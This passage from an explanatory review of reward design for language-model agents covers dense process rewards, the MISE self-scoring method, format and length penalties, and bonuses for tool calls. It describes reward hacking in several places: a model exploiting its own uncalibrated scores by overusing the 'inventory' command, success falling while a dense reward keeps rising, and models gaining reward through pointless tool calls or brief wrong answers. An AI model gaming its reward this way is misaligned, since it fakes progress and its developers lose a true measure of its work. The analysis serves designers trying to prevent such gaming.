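The main model's own reward contains no dense term, as in Huang and Ontañón's two-policy method, so a failed attempt can't receive a higher reward than a successful one.

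Liu and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. The table gives success rates for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct without and with the method, averaged over three random seeds. GiGPO is a variant of GRPO that also calculates advantages for individual turns.

| Training algorithm | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 69.0% → 74.7% | 65.1% → 70.6% |
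| GiGPO | 88.8% → 90.4% | 67.4% → 75.3% |
| PPO | 68.0% → 76.6% | 57.3% → 69.3% |

A larger model with 7 billion parameters gained less, by 2.4 points on average on ALFWorld and 4.0 on WebShop. The researchers suggest that the larger model already tried a wide enough range of actions without help.

They also trained a model on the dense rewards alone. Its success rate on WebShop rose and then fell, while its dense reward kept rising. The way they built the reward may explain this. They trained a network to score each step so that the scores for an attempt added up to its outcome, which is at most 1. But on unfamiliar attempts, the total isn't limited to 1. Each step can score almost 1, so the total can grow with the number of steps, as it did for Gao and colleagues.

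The comparisons are not quite equal, because the copy needs its own training, which the 150 updates don't include. A control experiment partly addresses this by training the copy on outcome rewards instead of dense ones. WebShop success with GRPO was then 64.1%, compared with 70.6% for the full method and 65.1% for GRPO alone, so the extra training by itself didn't help. However, the standard deviations were between 4 and 6 points with three seeds, so the size of the full method's benefit is uncertain.

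Choosing which stored attempts to reuse mattered far more. When the main model learned from stored attempts picked at random, its success rate fell to 12.8%. The researchers attribute this to the many failures among the early attempts.

#### A model that scores its own actions

In *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model score its own actions. After a session, the model reads the whole record and gives each action 1 if it was useful and −1 if it wasn't. This is easier than judging an action in advance because the record includes how the session turned out. The method, MISE, averages each action's score with the reward from the environment.

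A model that scores itself can be wrong in a consistent direction, so MISE also rewards accurate scoring. It compares the share of actions that the model rated useful with the share of the task it completed. If the difference between them is g, the calibration reward is

2 × (1.2 − 2g, limited to between 0 and 1) − 1

The reward depends on the difference between the share of the task the model completes and the share of its actions it rates useful. The reward is 1 when the difference is 0.1 or less, falls to 0 at 0.35, and is −1 at 0.6 or more. For example, a model that completes 30% of a task but rates 90% of its actions useful gets −1.

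One test was a text game in which an agent navigates a house and cooks a meal. The table gives results for LLaMA3-8B. "Valid commands" is the share of the agent's commands that the game could carry out.

| Training | Valid commands | Success on new games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 17.2% |
| PPO on the game's rewards | 78.9% | 24.5% |
| With self-scores, not calibrated | 80.9% | 25.6% |
| With self-scores, calibrated | 77.6% | 28.9% |

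Without calibration, the model exploited its own scores. It rated the "inventory" command, which lists what the agent is carrying, as useful 81% of the time. After training, this command made up 24.3% of its actions, up from 8.5%. Calibration reduced the figure to 14.3%, still well above the original.

Calibration compares totals for a whole session, so it can only partly correct a bias towards one command. A model that overrates "inventory" and underrates something else by the same amount would still get a perfect calibration score. The model's individual judgments also remained unreliable. On 764 actions the researchers labelled by hand, the calibrated model's judgments matched their labels 72.3% of the time, up from 67.3% before training.

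Success still depended heavily on the accuracy of the scores. Replacing them with random scores lowered the success rate to 19.0%, below the rate from training on the game's own rewards, and reversing them lowered it to 0.2%. The paper reports single percentages without the variation between runs, so the smaller gaps, such as the one between PPO and uncalibrated scores, may be due to chance.

### Format and length

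Designers often add a format bonus, a reward for putting the answer where a program can find it. The model earns this bonus only once per answer, so the total is easy to limit. If correctness earns 1 and the format bonus is 0.1, a wrong answer can earn at most 0.1 and a correct one 1.1. The bonus can still do harm if the questions are so hard that the model rarely earns the reward for correctness, as with the partial credit in *Agnostics*.

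Length is harder to penalize, because a penalty for every token is a penalty per timestep. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and each token subtracts 0.001. A correct answer of 1,500 tokens then has a total reward of −0.5, while a wrong answer of ten tokens has −0.01, so the model gets more reward by giving up.

In the quotation task, Clay and colleagues discouraged extra text by reducing the reward for correct responses instead of penalizing every token. A correct response could lose up to half its reward this way, and a wrong response always received 0. Even a long correct response therefore received at least 0.5, so the model couldn't gain by being brief and wrong.

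Yang and colleagues describe several other designs. One gives no reward to any response above a token limit, and lowers the limit in each round of training. Another applies a penalty only beyond a threshold, and the penalty grows with the excess. They also point out that a discount factor below 1 would encourage brevity without an added reward term, although few researchers have tried it. With γ = 0.999, a correct answer would return 0.37 at 1,000 tokens and 0.14 at 2,000, while a wrong answer would return 0 at any length.

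### A bonus for tool calls

Suppose a model answers questions using a search engine. It can make up to 30 search calls before it answers, though most questions need three. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, and the designer adds a bonus b for every valid call to teach the model how to use the tool.

| Bonus | Correct after 3 calls | Wrong after 30 calls | Correct after 30 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
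| 0.05 per call | 1.15 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.01 per call | 1.03 | 0.30 | 1.30 |
| 0.05 for the first call only | 1.05 | 0.05 | 1.05 |

If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each search call earns a bonus of 0.05, a model that makes 30 pointless searches and answers incorrectly earns more than one that answers correctly after three. With a bonus of b per call, this happens when 30b is greater than 1 + 3b, so when b is above 1/27, or about 0.037. For a correct answer with no calls to earn more than the 30 pointless searches, b must be below 1/30.

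With a bonus of 0.01 per call, a correct answer earns more than all 30 calls combined, but the model still earns the most by making every call and then answering correctly. Its accuracy might not change, so the designer would notice the problem only from the number of calls, which would be ten times as high as necessary.

Extra calls can also lower accuracy. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering a hard question correctly after three calls, but no chance after 30, because the search results fill its context window. With a reward of b = 0.01 per call, the expected total reward is 0.23 for three calls and 0.30 for 30. For three calls to have the higher expected reward, b would have to be below 0.0074.

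Rewarding only the first valid call removes the incentive to repeat it. On the hard question, the honest attempt now has an expected reward of 0.25, compared with 0.05 for 30 pointless calls. A one-time bonus can also be as large as 0.1 while keeping the loss in success rate to at most 10 percentage points, whereas a bonus for every call can be no more than 0.0033.

Even this bonus rewards the model for making a call on questions it could answer by itself. Giving the bonus only when the answer is correct, as DIVER does, limits the harm but doesn't help a model that hasn't yet answered correctly.

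The MISE results suggest that any reward for valid commands should be small. The agent with uncalibrated scores issued the largest share of valid commands but succeeded less often than the calibrated one, and a command such as "inventory" can be valid without advancing the task. A designer who only wants to prevent malformed calls may not need a reward. Yang and colleagues describe decoding methods that block any token that would break the required syntax, so every call is well formed from the start and there is no validity bonus for the model to collect.
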